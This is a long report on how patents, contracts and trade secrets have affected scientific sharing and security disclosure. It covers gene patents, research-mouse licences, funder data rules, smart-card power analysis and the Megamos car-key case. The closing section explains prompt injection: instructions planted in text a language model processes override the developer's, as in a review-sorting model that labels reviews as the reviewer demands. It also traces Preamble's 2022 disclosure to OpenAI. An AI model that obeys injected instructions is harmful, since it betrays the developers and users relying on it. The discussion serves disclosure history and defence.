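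Obtaining physical materials such as cell lines and engineered animals was a much bigger problem. Respondents said that other academics had failed to fulfil 18% of their requests, and companies 33%. Among genomics researchers, refusals by academics appear to have risen from about 10% in the survey of geneticists in 2000. Walsh and colleagues estimate that unfulfilled requests to academics caused scientists to abandon just over one project a year for every ten researchers.

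Contracts also caused more delay than patents did. Material transfer agreements accompanied 42% of requests, and 8% of academics had to stop work for more than a month while negotiating one, compared with about 1% who lost that much time over a patent. Suppliers asked for reach-through rights in 38% of the agreements and for restrictions on publishing in 30%. Companies sought publication restrictions in 58% of their agreements, and universities in 18%.

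A patent on the requested material did not significantly affect whether a scientist received it. Requests for drugs were much less likely to succeed than other requests, and each additional competing laboratory lowered the odds by about 6%. Suppliers who had engaged in business, such as licensing an invention or starting a company, refused more often. In The Scientist's *Tying Up Science*, Walsh concluded that "the problem is not patents per se" but a mix of scientific competition and broader commercial interests.

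Only 3% of the researchers on the three proteins had stopped a project over a patent in the previous two years, even though many different organisations held patents in their fields and the commercial stakes were high. The patent office had granted more than 760 patents since 1995 related to just one of the proteins, epidermal growth factor. A larger share of these researchers, 30%, had not received the last material they asked for.

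These answers are hard to reconcile with a 10–20% loss of citations. If only one academic in twenty checks for patents, fear of a lawsuit is unlikely to deter so many. In a later essay, Murray and Stern suggest that patents may act indirectly, for instance through material transfer agreements. The finding that patented materials were no harder to obtain counts against this explanation, although a patent might still lead a supplier to demand stricter terms. Company scientists may account for some of the missing citations. Walsh and colleagues found that 60% of a separate, selected sample of industry researchers checked for patents. Murray and Stern could not tell whether the missing citations would have come from company or academic papers.

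### Celera's contracts and gene patents

Two studies of the human genome measured later research more directly and reached opposite results. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were racing to sequence human DNA. The public project released its data freely, under rules known as the Bermuda Principles. Celera restricted redistribution of its data by contract and required a licence for commercial use. Written Description's *Heidi Williams* (2011) stresses that these restrictions were not gene patents.

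Celera's control over a gene lasted at most two years, ending when the public project resequenced it. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) used this temporary control to measure how Celera's restrictions affected research and product development, and found that they reduced both by about 20 to 30%. Genes that Celera sequenced first might have been less interesting to begin with, but the result held across a range of statistical models. The study appeared in a journal in 2013, and several parties cited it in the US Supreme Court case over Myriad Genetics' patents on genes linked to breast cancer.

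Its relevance to patents was less clear, so Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams studied gene patents themselves. US applications that claim a gene must give its exact sequence, which let the researchers match each application to a gene. For each gene, they counted scientific publications and checked whether it had been used in clinical trials and diagnostic tests. Patented genes had attracted more research than others even before they were patented, so a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would have made patents look beneficial.

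They dealt with this problem in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, since the two groups had attracted similar amounts of research before filing. Second, they used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, and within a given technical unit and year, applications are assigned to examiners largely by chance. If patents deter research, genes whose applications went to lenient examiners should attract less research.

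Neither approach showed much effect, and Sampat and Williams (2019) conclude in the published version that gene patents had "no quantitatively important effect" on later innovation. In the working paper, even the less precise examiner comparison ruled out increases or decreases of more than about 6% in published research and clinical trials. For diagnostic tests, it could not rule out a fall of up to 20%. The results also did not support Kitch's view that patents encourage later work.

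Both findings can be right because Celera's contracts restricted access to gene sequences and gene patents did not. A scientist who wanted to study a patented gene could download its sequence from a public database and start work without contacting the patent owner. If only Celera had sequenced the gene, the scientist had to accept the company's terms, sequence it independently or wait for the public project. Sampat and Williams cite DuPont's restrictions on the genetically engineered OncoMouse as another case in which the owner controlled access, and an earlier study had found that those restrictions also reduced later research.

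Patent owners may also choose not to enforce their rights against academics. The chief executive of Human Genome Sciences, which held a well-known gene patent, publicly promised not to block academic research on the gene. Allowing such research can be profitable, since academics may discover uses that the company had not thought of and can later license. But Sampat and Williams could not rule out that the effect was small because gene patents covered less than people feared, or because researchers and companies ignored them. Licences are nearly always confidential, so it is difficult to tell which explanation is correct.

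The gene study cannot show what would happen if patents were unavailable. The patent office had published both the successful and the unsuccessful applications, so the inventions in both groups were already public. Without the prospect of a patent, some owners might have kept their discoveries secret. Celera had tried to patent its sequences, and when that largely failed, it relied on restrictive contracts. When the Supreme Court made some diagnostic methods harder to patent in 2012, one law firm advised its clients to take "a renewed look at trade secret law".

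Results for genes may not carry over to software either. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), whose work Sampat and Williams discuss, studied patents whose validity was challenged before a US appeals court. Because the court assigns judges more or less at random, they could estimate the effect of invalidating a patent. On average, invalidation increased citations from later patents by 50%. They found no such increase in the field that includes most gene patents, so it must have come from other technologies. Citations have the weaknesses already described, but the result is a reason not to assume that patents are harmless in every field.

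### When could rights deter the use of AI safety research?

The clearest harm in these studies arose when an owner controlled something that researchers needed and could not easily make. When Walsh and colleagues asked scientists why they had requested their most recent material instead of making it, time and cost scored an average of 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, lack of equipment or expertise 3.1, and patents 1.6. Restrictive licences also seem to do the most damage in this situation, because researchers with no alternative must accept the terms or give up. The evidence that having many separate owners deters research is weaker. It consists mainly of the larger drop in citations in crowded patent fields, and the survey of the three proteins found little sign of such deterrence.

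A safety method that anyone can re-implement from a paper doesn't meet the condition of control. If a university patents the filter from the earlier hypothetical case, a second university can still write its own version without asking the owner for anything. The owner might never find out, and would have little to gain from suing. Going by the Walsh survey, most academics would not check for a patent, although no general research exemption would protect them if the owner sued.

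Patents may be more likely to deter an AI company that wants to build the filter into a product, because the company has enough money to be worth suing and its lawyers may look for patents before launch. The company may also combine the filter with many other techniques, so the problem of many owners could arise if enough of them are patented, which depends on what AI developers and universities patent. The lack of any marked fall in clinical trials on patented genes is mildly reassuring, because trials are a commercial stage of research. But deterring companies would matter more for safety than deterring academics, because a filter protects the public only if developers install it.

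The paper may also leave out something essential, such as the training data. If the university trained the filter on a private collection of attacks, other groups could reproduce the code but not necessarily the filter's performance. The university would then control an input much as Celera did. A contract that lets other groups use the collection but not pass it on would limit who could check their results. Data could also have many-owner problems, because a large dataset may combine material from many sources with different terms.

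A developer's control over its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, depends largely on whether it has released them. Once researchers have downloaded a copy, the developer cannot easily take it back. Licence terms may still forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce them only if it finds out who has broken them. A developer that keeps its weights private has complete control over who uses them, even without a patent.

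Access to a model that runs only on its developer's computers most fully meets the conditions of control and restrictive terms. The developer can set terms for every account, monitor how researchers use the model and end their access. Researchers can sometimes switch to another model, but that doesn't help if they want to know whether this particular one is safe. Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced it again, but outsiders have no practical way to recreate a specific commercial model.

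## Which funder policies made scientists share more, and how is that known?

A research funder can bargain with the owner of something scientists need, or it can attach conditions to its own grants. The strongest evidence comes from bargaining in 1998 and 1999, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) obtained easier terms from the chemical company DuPont for two kinds of patented research mice. The evidence for most grant conditions is much weaker, usually a count of how many scientists complied.

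### The DuPont mouse agreements

Geneticists study human diseases in mice whose genes they have altered. Three patented techniques from the 1980s made these alterations far more precise. Knock-out methods delete a chosen gene, OncoMouse methods insert a gene that makes the animal prone to cancer, and Cre-lox switches a gene on or off in one type of tissue. The University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent, and scientists could buy knock-out mice at roughly cost from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository. DuPont controlled the other two. Its scientists had developed Cre-lox, and it had an exclusive licence to Harvard's OncoMouse patent because it had helped fund the work.

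DuPont's terms applied even to mice that academics had engineered themselves. According to Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, before sharing such a mouse, both scientists had to sign DuPont's licence, pay a fee and use a formal material transfer agreement. They also had to report to DuPont every year on their experiments and grant it reach-through rights over any commercial product that followed. Very few institutions signed. Engineering a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patent. Some scientists swapped mice informally, against their universities' advice. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that the laboratory would supply OncoMice without a licence, but nobody made a similar offer for Cre-lox mice.

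The Cre-lox agreement, NIH's *Memorandum of understanding* (1998), took effect on 1 July 1998. It let the agency's own scientists use the technique for free in non-commercial research, and DuPont agreed to offer the same terms to institutions that NIH funded. The agreement dropped the annual reports and reach-through rights. It excluded work on plants, the creation of libraries of altered mouse stem cells, and anything for a company's direct benefit. A university that received a mouse could not pass it on without DuPont's permission. A company that wanted one had to pay DuPont, and NIH had to tell DuPont which company was asking. A similar agreement for OncoMice, NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999), took effect a year later.

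Neither agreement set up inspections or penalties. A scientist who went beyond the permitted uses would be infringing the patent, as before, so enforcement was still up to DuPont. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* describes a separate deal in which DuPont allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

### What happened to research on the mice

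The agreements changed the terms for two techniques but not for knock-out mice. This gave Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont, Julian Kolev and Scott Stern a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control affect similar groups differently. They matched 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them, all published between 1987 and 1998. The agreements affected 28 Cre-lox mice and 102 OncoMice. The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 mice with spontaneous mutations.

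The five economists then counted citations to each article up to 2006 and applied the difference-in-differences method that Murray and Stern had used for patents. Citations are a better measure of use here than in most fields. As the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains, scientists who work with an engineered mouse customarily cite the article that introduced it. Experiments take time to reach print, so the economists treated the year of each agreement and the following year as a transition period. A draft of their study gives these changes for the years after that, relative to the comparison mice:

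| Citations to articles on Cre-lox mice and OncoMice | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| All citations, first three years after the transition | +22% |
| All citations, later years | +43% |
| Senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Senior authors who had | +13% (could be chance) |
| Subject keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Subject keywords already in use | −7.5% (could be chance) |
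| Journals that had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| Journals that had | +20% |

The standard error of the main estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 47%. Most of the growth came from newcomers and new topics. A laboratory that already had the mice could carry on much as before, but one with a speculative idea was unlikely to pay a high price to start an experiment that might fail. This may also help explain why so few scientists in the Walsh survey blamed patents for stopping a project, since people who never entered a field have no abandoned project to report.

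Before the agreements, citations to DuPont's mice had followed much the same path as citations to knock-out mice. This supports the comparison, which would mislead if interest in DuPont's mice had been about to grow anyway. The year-by-year figures are imprecise, though, because there were so few Cre-lox mice. Scientists had lobbied for easier terms for years, but they could not have known when DuPont would agree, so they had little reason to delay projects until then.

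It is harder to tell which change mattered. The agreements removed DuPont's conditions, and the Jackson Laboratory also began supplying Cre-lox mice. OncoMice had already been available there for years, at some legal risk. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice and 27% for OncoMice, which suggests that a reliable supply added something, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal effect. The type of research also suggests that supply mattered. For Cre-lox, citations in basic-science journals more than doubled and those in applied journals did not change. For OncoMice, only applied citations rose, by 57%. Scientists already had OncoMice, so the main change was that DuPont no longer claimed a share of later products, and that claim would have deterred mostly applied work.

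In the final version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the engineering of new mice, though scientists might have had less reason to create them once others could use them so freely. A companion paper, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010), reports that company patenting around Cre-lox did not seem to change. This is expected, since DuPont had kept its commercial rights. It does not show that companies would have been equally unaffected if NIH had demanded free use for everyone.

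The agreements also left some academics dissatisfied. The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice* reported that in 2003 DuPont was claiming rights over most of the genetically engineered animals used in cancer research, and quoted one scientist who called this "a terrible thing for cancer research".

The study measures how much scientists used the mice, not how often they granted each other's requests. But it is the best evidence that a funder's intervention increased research by opening access. Many mouse geneticists already wanted to share, and NIH removed a company's conditions that hindered them, without ordering anyone to share.

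### A funder that checks every paper

Aligning Science Across Parkinson's (ASAP), which funds Parkinson's research, requires its scientists to post a preprint, a public version of the manuscript, by the time they submit it to a journal. The final article must be free to read immediately, under a licence that allows reuse. In 2021 its rules, set out in *Open science takes on Parkinson's disease*, also required scientists to make data, code and laboratory protocols public when the preprint appeared. *From policy to practice* (Dumanis, Ratan and colleagues, 2023) gives the deadline as publication, which is easier to meet.

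Each of the 35 research teams must use part of its grant to hire a full-time project manager, whose duties include helping the team follow these rules. The managers send in most of the manuscripts, and a web search finds others that acknowledge the funder. Software from the company DataSeer then lists the datasets, code, protocols and materials in each paper, and a DataSeer employee writes a report on what is missing. ASAP's staff review the report and send it to the authors. If the next version still falls short, the authors get another report.

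Dumanis and colleagues compared the first and second versions of 19 papers that went through this process between March and October 2022. The table covers outputs the teams had produced themselves.

| Output | Shared in first version | Shared in second version | Average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 13 of 108 (12%) | 95 of 137 (69%) | 29%, then 62% |
| Code and software | 2 of 31 (6%) | 21 of 32 (66%) | 13%, then 44% |
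| Protocols | 12 of 89 (13%) | 52 of 99 (53%) | 17%, then 60% |
| Laboratory materials | 0 of 424 | 28 of 428 (7%) | 0%, then 2% |

The overall percentages for data and code rose more than the per-paper averages, probably because a few papers with many datasets or programs improved a lot. The per-paper averages are a better guide to what a typical team did.

Some of the improvement was in labelling. New code counted as shared only if it had a permanent identifier, so a program already public on GitHub would not have counted without one. Many of the scientists did not know they could get an identifier for GitHub code through a free archive. When datasets were still missing, the most common explanation was that a collaborator not funded by ASAP had produced them. Registering cell lines and other materials took time and money, but this obstacle matters less in AI safety research, where the outputs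 are mostly code and data.

There was no comparison group, and authors often add links to their data as publication approaches. *A descriptive analysis of the data availability statements accompanying medRxiv preprints* gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Of 3,938 preprints on medRxiv, a site for health research, 23% had open data. Of the 155 that had since been published in journals with a data statement the researchers could classify, 38% did. The published group may have been more open from the start, and many journals have their own data rules, but sharing can evidently increase somewhat without a funder checking anything.

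ASAP's increase was much larger and came straight after a list of specific corrections, so the checks probably caused a good part of it. But the study covered only 19 papers, and the scheme's evaluators worked for the funder, its contractors or their partners. The study also could not show whether other scientists used the extra data.

*The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* examined 555 papers that biologists at the University of Edinburgh published from 2014 to 2023 and found preprints for only 22% of them. A rule requiring every grantee to post preprints would therefore change what most biologists do, and it would make results public before journal review, which can take months.

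### The Bermuda Principles

The Human Genome Project set a far shorter deadline. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed that the project's laboratories would release human DNA sequences directly into public databases, ideally within 24 hours. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* reports that they also pledged not to patent the sequences or give anyone privileged early access. Formal policies were in place by early 1998, and that year the project extended the rule to the mouse, the fruit fly and the other species it was sequencing.

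Immediate release of data was a sharp break with custom. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler, who helped to put the genome online, says that successful investigators used to hold on to their data as long as they could. Since 1992, the Human Genome Project's US funders had required release within six months. Immediate release also made it harder for anyone to patent the sequences later.

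*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of DNA sequences to biologists who studied a small worm, *C. elegans*. These biologists had shared unfinished maps of the worm's genes since the 1970s and 1980s to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm's genome, brought the practice to the Human Genome Project. By 1995, before any funder required it, scientists in their community were encouraging daily release of human sequences.

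Germany, Japan and France had or were planning policies that conflicted with daily release, some of them meant to promote patents or give national companies an advantage. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so they could set the terms. When Germany and Japan did not formally adopt the principles, the project's US leaders warned in letters that laboratories would have to leave the consortium if they did not comply. Nobody could monitor daily release closely, and the funders never fully enforced it.

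Scientists also worried that others would use their data to publish first, the main fear geneticists reported in the surveys. Between 1998 and 2003, the project revised its rules several times to clarify what users of the data could publish while the laboratories that produced it prepared their own articles. Without some such protection, daily release would have meant asking scientists to give up the credit their careers depended on.

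The evidence compares release times before and after the rule within one very large project, the Human Genome Project. Release times fell from months to about a day, but the internet had just made daily release practical, and from 1998 the race with Celera gave the public laboratories another reason to hurry. Sulston and Waterston were already largely doing what the rule required. The rule probably had more effect on reluctant laboratories, because they faced exclusion if they did not comply, but no study has compared them with similar laboratories that faced no such threat. Williams's study of Celera's restrictions supports the case for open release, but it does not show whether a funder's rule causes it.

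The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) applies a similar policy permanently. It is a partnership of universities, public funders and drug companies that works out the three-dimensional shapes of human proteins. Since its launch in the early 2000s, it has put these shapes in a public database and declined to patent them. Funders can check the database for themselves. Drug companies help pay for the work because they can still patent medicines they develop from it. The SGC's large output shows that research without patents can attract company money, but not that the policy changed anyone's behaviour, because scientists who dislike the policy need not join.

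### NIH's general rules

NIH has also tried to influence research at all the institutions it funds, starting with their contracts. By the late 1990s, scientists were complaining about the paperwork that came with cell lines, mice and other research tools. In the National Academies' *Finding the Path* (1999), a negotiator for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, described "tremendous delay" that especially hurt researchers in short-term jobs. The head of MIT's licensing office replied that exchanges between universities were often painless because most used a standard one-page agreement.

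In its guidelines on research tools, published on 23 December 1999, NIH made universities responsible for the "timely disclosure" of their scientists' findings and told them to avoid contracts that unduly limited the freedom to publish. NIH said a sponsor could reasonably ask for a delay of 30 to 60 days, which gave universities a figure to use in negotiations. Universities had to apply these principles themselves, contract by contract. Ferguson, in a manual for technology transfer officers, describes the guidelines as a useful reference.

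There is little sign that the guidelines solved the problem of publication delays and restrictions. Surveys of technology transfer officers in 2001 and biomedical researchers in 2004 found that many universities still had no ban on long delays and many companies still sought publication restrictions. The problem may have been worse before the guidelines, and universities may have refused many of the companies' demands. Neither survey repeated questions from an earlier round, so neither can show whether the guidelines helped.

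NIH's later rules applied to data and published papers:

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sharing, October 2003 | A sharing plan, or reasons for not sharing, in applications for $500,000 or more in any year | NIH programme staff | Sharing becomes a formal condition of later grants |
| Data management and sharing, January 2023 | A plan for all research that produces scientific data, with release by publication or the end of the grant, whichever comes first | NIH programme staff, mainly through progress reports | Extra conditions, loss of the grant or weaker prospects for future funding |
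| Public access, April 2008 | Accepted manuscripts free to read in NIH's online archive within 12 months of publication | NIH, by matching papers to grants | Since 2013, a hold on the next year's money |
| Public access, July 2025 | The same manuscripts free to read on the day of publication | NIH, by matching papers to grants | Action against current or future funding |

The clearest evidence comes from NIH's public access policy. In 2005 NIH began asking scientists to deposit their manuscripts, and fewer than 5% did so in the first months. After NIH made deposit compulsory in 2008, compliance rose to about three quarters. It rose again in 2013, when NIH began withholding money from scientists who had not complied. These are before-and-after comparisons, but increases this large, each following a stricter rule, are hard to explain unless the rules caused them.

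Depositing a manuscript is easy, however. It takes a few minutes, and by then the journal has accepted the paper and any patent application should be on file. Scientists who share data or code may lose an advantage over their rivals, so the success of the access rule is a poor guide to how they would respond to a rule that required such sharing.

The 2003 data rule seems to have achieved much less. Refusals were about as widespread in the 2013 survey of life scientists as in 2000. Most grants fell below the $500,000 threshold, and reviewers did not count the sharing plan when they scored an application, so a weak plan did little harm to an application. The rule may have contributed to the growing use of public repositories, but journals and other funders were promoting them too.

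The 2023 rule covers far more research and also limits how long scientists can delay sharing data. They must release it by the end of the grant, even if they never publish a paper. If the duty began only at publication, they could postpone it by delaying the paper, whether to seek a patent or to stay ahead of a rival. The grant may still end several years after the discovery. The free-access rules don't limit this delay, because they apply only once a journal has accepted a paper.

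### When "available on request" means no

Authors can satisfy many data-sharing rules by stating in the paper where readers can find the data, and they often write that they will supply it on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) tested these promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*. They examined 3,556 articles that the open-access publisher BioMed Central released in January 2019. Of these, 3,416 contained a data statement, so counting statements alone would have shown 96% compliance.

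The three researchers then wrote to request the data behind the 1,792 articles whose statements indicated a willingness to share. Only 254 authors replied, and 122 provided the data (6.8% of those asked). Some messages probably went to old addresses or looked like spam, and health researchers may have good reason to be careful with patients' records when a stranger asks. A close colleague with a specific project would no doubt have done better. Even so, the statements were a poor guide to whether a stranger could get the data.

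The search for human genetic data described earlier had a better result. Genetics already had public databases and an expectation that authors would use them, and most of the data was available without a request. Requests recovered only about a quarter of the rest. Both results support requiring authors to deposit data before publication, when a journal can still delay the paper or a funder can delay the next payment, rather than accepting a promise to share data on request afterwards.

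## How have patents and trade secrets affected the disclosure of computer security flaws?

When a security researcher withholds a finding, users of the flawed product stay exposed until its maker learns of the flaw and fixes it. Few statistics exist on how often patents or trade secrets cause such delays, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Three cases with well-documented dates involve smart cards, car keys and language models. In each, the people who found the flaw reported it privately before publishing anything. The fix and the news of the flaw often reached people at different times, so they need separate dates.

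### Smart cards and differential power analysis

A smart card, such as a bank card with a chip, holds a secret key that it uses to prove it is genuine. In the late 1990s Paul Kocher and his colleagues at Cryptography Research, a small company, discovered that they could recover these keys by measuring the power a card used while it calculated. They called the technique differential power analysis (DPA). They tried it on many smart cards, and all of them were vulnerable.

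The company approached the card industry first. SecureIDNews' *A new license fee for every smart card?* (2005) reports that the company demonstrated the attack to Visa, the electronic-cash scheme Mondex and others, who then brought in the companies that made their chips and cards. Kit Rodgers, Cryptography Research's vice president of licensing, said that under non-disclosure agreements it showed these manufacturers how to reduce the leak. It also told them it would return to seek licence fees once it had its patents.

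The *Australian Financial Review* first reported the attack on 6 June 1998. Three days later, Kocher (1998) posted *Differential Power Analysis* to a public mailing list, explaining the attack with a worked example and inviting readers to pass the message on. He was much less specific about defences. He named general approaches, such as adding noise to the power signal or designing the cryptography to stay secure when some information leaks, and mentioned that the company had patents pending on its techniques. In 1999 he and two colleagues published a conference paper on the attack, which also discussed ways to build secure systems on hardware that leaks information.

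Kocher's message explained the attack but said little about the defences. A researcher worried only about misuse would normally publicise the fix and hold back the attack. The newspaper story may have forced Kocher to explain the attack sooner than he wanted, but it gave him no reason to be brief about the defences. More likely, he was brief because the company planned to sell them.

The company had already filed its patent applications, so patent law did not require this secrecy. The company may have wanted to keep later improvements patentable, or to give manufacturers a reason to sign an agreement. At the time, US applications stayed secret until a patent was granted, but the company also applied in Europe, where the patent office publishes applications after 18 months. Detailed descriptions of the fixes therefore probably became public around 2000.

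Manufacturers seem to have followed the company's advice without waiting for the patents, and protected most smart card chips within a few years, according to *Smart card vulnerability, license fees and patent law* (Corum, 2009). Cryptography Research announced in April 2004 that it had received a series of patents on the countermeasures, and it opened a licensing programme that November. By then, Rodgers said, virtually every chip card on the market used the patented techniques. He had an interest in saying this because he was trying to sell licences to the cards' makers, some of whom may have devised their own defences. If he was broadly right, most cards had the protection years before the company asked their makers to pay for it.

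Visa was an exception because it had agreed early on to pay. Cryptography Research sued it in 2004 for breach of contract and patent infringement. According to the lawsuit, Visa had bought a licence in 1998 that covered all its suppliers, at a reported $0.25 per card, but later ended the licence and stopped paying while continuing to use the countermeasures. The two companies settled in September 2008 on confidential terms. A trial might have established how much of the industry's protection came from the patented methods.

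After the settlement, other companies had more reason to pay for licences. By May 2009, three of the six largest chip makers had them. Jacob (2009), in *Cryptography Research Announces License Agreement with Samsung*, reports that Samsung took one in June, when Cryptography Research held about 50 patents on DPA countermeasures. Samsung's licence allowed its customers to develop their own software countermeasures for its chips without a separate licence. A developer using an unlicensed chip might therefore have needed permission even for a defence it wrote itself.

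The prospect of a patent probably helped the fix reach manufacturers in 1998. Cryptography Research was far smaller than the companies it advised, and without patents, only its non-disclosure agreements could have stopped them from using its methods for free. A university group might have published everything at once, which would also have helped companies that never saw a demonstration. Few smart card companies were in that position, since six manufacturers made about 96% of the chips by Rodgers's estimate. Makers of other devices with the same weakness may have had to wait for the published descriptions.

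### The Megamos Crypto car immobiliser

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key answers a coded challenge correctly. Megamos Crypto, one of the most widely used immobilisers, protected many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models. Thales developed the algorithm that calculates the answer, and another company, EM, made the chips. The algorithm was a trade secret, and the dispute over it involved no patent.

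Three computer scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Birmingham in England decided to test the system. *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) reports that local police had told them of unexplained car thefts. The researchers first had to find out what the algorithm was. Having a laboratory work it out from the chip would have cost about €50,000, according to Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, in a critique of the later court decision that barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces at length. The researchers instead extracted it from the software of Tango Programmer, a product for making car keys that a Bulgarian company sold for about €1,000.

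The researchers found three weaknesses. Two of them, poor choices of key and careless ways of updating keys, were not at issue in court. The third was in the design of the algorithm, which the researchers wanted to print to explain the weakness. They told EM about their findings in November 2012, offered to help develop a workaround or a replacement, and planned to publish at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper on 23 May 2013. It asked them to remove the secret details, and when they refused, it sought an injunction from the High Court in London.

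English law generally allowed people to learn a secret by studying a product they had bought. Volkswagen argued that the makers of Tango Programmer had probably obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. Someone who receives secret information in such circumstances can have a duty to keep it confidential. The universities replied that the information was lawfully available. The judge had to decide only whether Volkswagen's side would probably win at a full trial, and he thought it would. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, he made Thales a party to the case because Thales most likely owned the secret.

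On this reasoning, the researchers would have been in a much stronger legal position if they had spent fifty times as much and had a laboratory examine the chip, even though a car thief would have learned the same from the resulting paper. The confidentiality claim therefore depended on how the researchers had obtained the algorithm, which did not affect how dangerous it was to publish it.

The judge did consider the danger separately. He weighed academic free speech against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", as quoted in Communications of the ACM, and thought that responsible academics would have agreed to wait longer. Carolina and Paterson objected that security researchers commonly allow six weeks for software flaws and six months for hardware flaws, and that these researchers had allowed nine months. Researchers also set the publication date in advance,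 because a manufacturer with no deadline has little reason to hurry. The court accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen hearing so late.

Volkswagen had some reason to ask for time, since it could not update a chip in a car key as easily as software. But many of the cars would stay on the road for a decade or more, so a delay of a year or two could not protect most of them unless Volkswagen also replaced their chips. Anyone could also buy Tango Programmer and extract the algorithm from it, as the researchers had, so secrecy protected the cars only against thieves who lacked the skill or had not thought of it.

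The judge granted the injunction on 25 June 2013. It barred the authors from publishing key sections of the paper, and they withdrew it entirely. *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack* (Satter, 2013) reports that the University of Birmingham said it was disappointed but would defer publication. Verdult still spoke at the conference that August but could not discuss the flaw in the algorithm. He and his colleagues also posted a cryptographic hash of the finished paper, a string of characters computed from its text. The hash revealed none of the paper's contents, but they could use it to prove that the paper already existed if another team published the same result first.

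Lawyers negotiated for a long time without result. After an informal meeting in London in autumn 2014, Volkswagen agreed to publication if the authors removed one sentence. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, the sentence explicitly described one component of the chip's calculations. Bart Jacobs, who led the research group at Radboud, said that leaving it out made the full algorithm harder to reconstruct but did not affect the scientific content. The paper appeared on 11 August 2015, two years later than planned.

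The researchers had also found a simple protection against one of their three attacks. Car owners with a suitable device could apply it themselves by changing a few settings in the chip's memory. The protection did not depend on the secret algorithm, so the researchers could perhaps have published it separately in 2013. But they withdrew the whole paper, not only the disputed part, and owners could not read about the protection until 2015.

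The same university had won a similar case five years earlier, in July 2008, when a Dutch court allowed it to publish flaws in the Mifare Classic, a chip used in the Dutch public transport card. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reports that the judge relied on freedom of expression and the importance of publishing scientific research in a democratic society. According to Computable, the university's responsible handling of the disclosure also counted in its favour. Volkswagen could sue in England because one of the researchers had since moved to Birmingham. The facts of the two disputes differed, so the Dutch court might also have ruled against the university over Megamos. Still, how much a trade secret delays a paper seems to depend partly on which court hears the case.

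The researchers themselves allowed nine months before publication as a precaution. The trade-secret claim caused the next two years of delay, since Volkswagen would have had little legal basis for stopping the paper without it. The judge's concern about theft made him more willing to enforce the claim. But the eventual agreement required the removal of only one sentence, so most of the paper could probably have appeared on time if the two sides had agreed to this in 2013. The researchers are partly responsible for the delay, because they refused to remove anything when Volkswagen first asked.

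### Prompt injection

Language models receive an application developer's instructions and users' text as one continuous stream. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that the model is only meant to process, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. For example, a model that sorts customer reviews might give a review whatever label the reviewer demanded.

Preamble, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, found the prompt injection weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 in early May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble released this account on 22 September, after the attack had become public. The programmer Simon Willison had named the attack "prompt injection"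 in a blog post on 12 September, and in another on 17 September he guessed that AI vendors already knew about the problem.

Preamble's account is self-reported, and the company edited it in or after December 2022, since it links to a guide from that month. Patent records provide an independent check on part of it. *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026), the company's second patent on the subject, lists two provisional applications filed on 4 and 12 May 2022, both titled "Mitigation for Command Injection in GPT". Preamble therefore knew of the weakness by 4 May, the day after it says it reported it to OpenAI. The records do not show what it told OpenAI. Preamble also refers readers to a research preprint on such attacks, so it may have published some of its findings before 22 September.

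| Date | Step in Preamble's patents |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2022 | First provisional application |
| 12 May 2022 | Second provisional application |
| 4 May 2023 | Full application, on the last day of the priority year |
| November 2023 | Publication due under the 18-month rule |
| 8 October 2024 | Further application, based on the first |
| 15 October 2024 | First patent granted, as listed in Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* |
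| 28 April 2026 | Second patent granted |

Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, writes in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that it decided not to share its exact methods because the attack was so simple and effective. Safety is a plausible reason for secrecy, because anyone who could type a sentence could have copied the attack. But McHugh also writes that the flaw was not a critical threat to customers at the time, since the models had no access to the internet or to company databases. That weakens the case for secrecy, although the company may have expected the danger to grow as models gained such access, which they later did.

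Preamble's silence also left developers who built applications on GPT-3 that summer unaware that their users could override the instructions. Preamble could have warned them in general terms without publishing working examples. It eventually released its account to establish "an accurate historical record", which suggests it wanted credit for the discovery once others had begun to discuss it.

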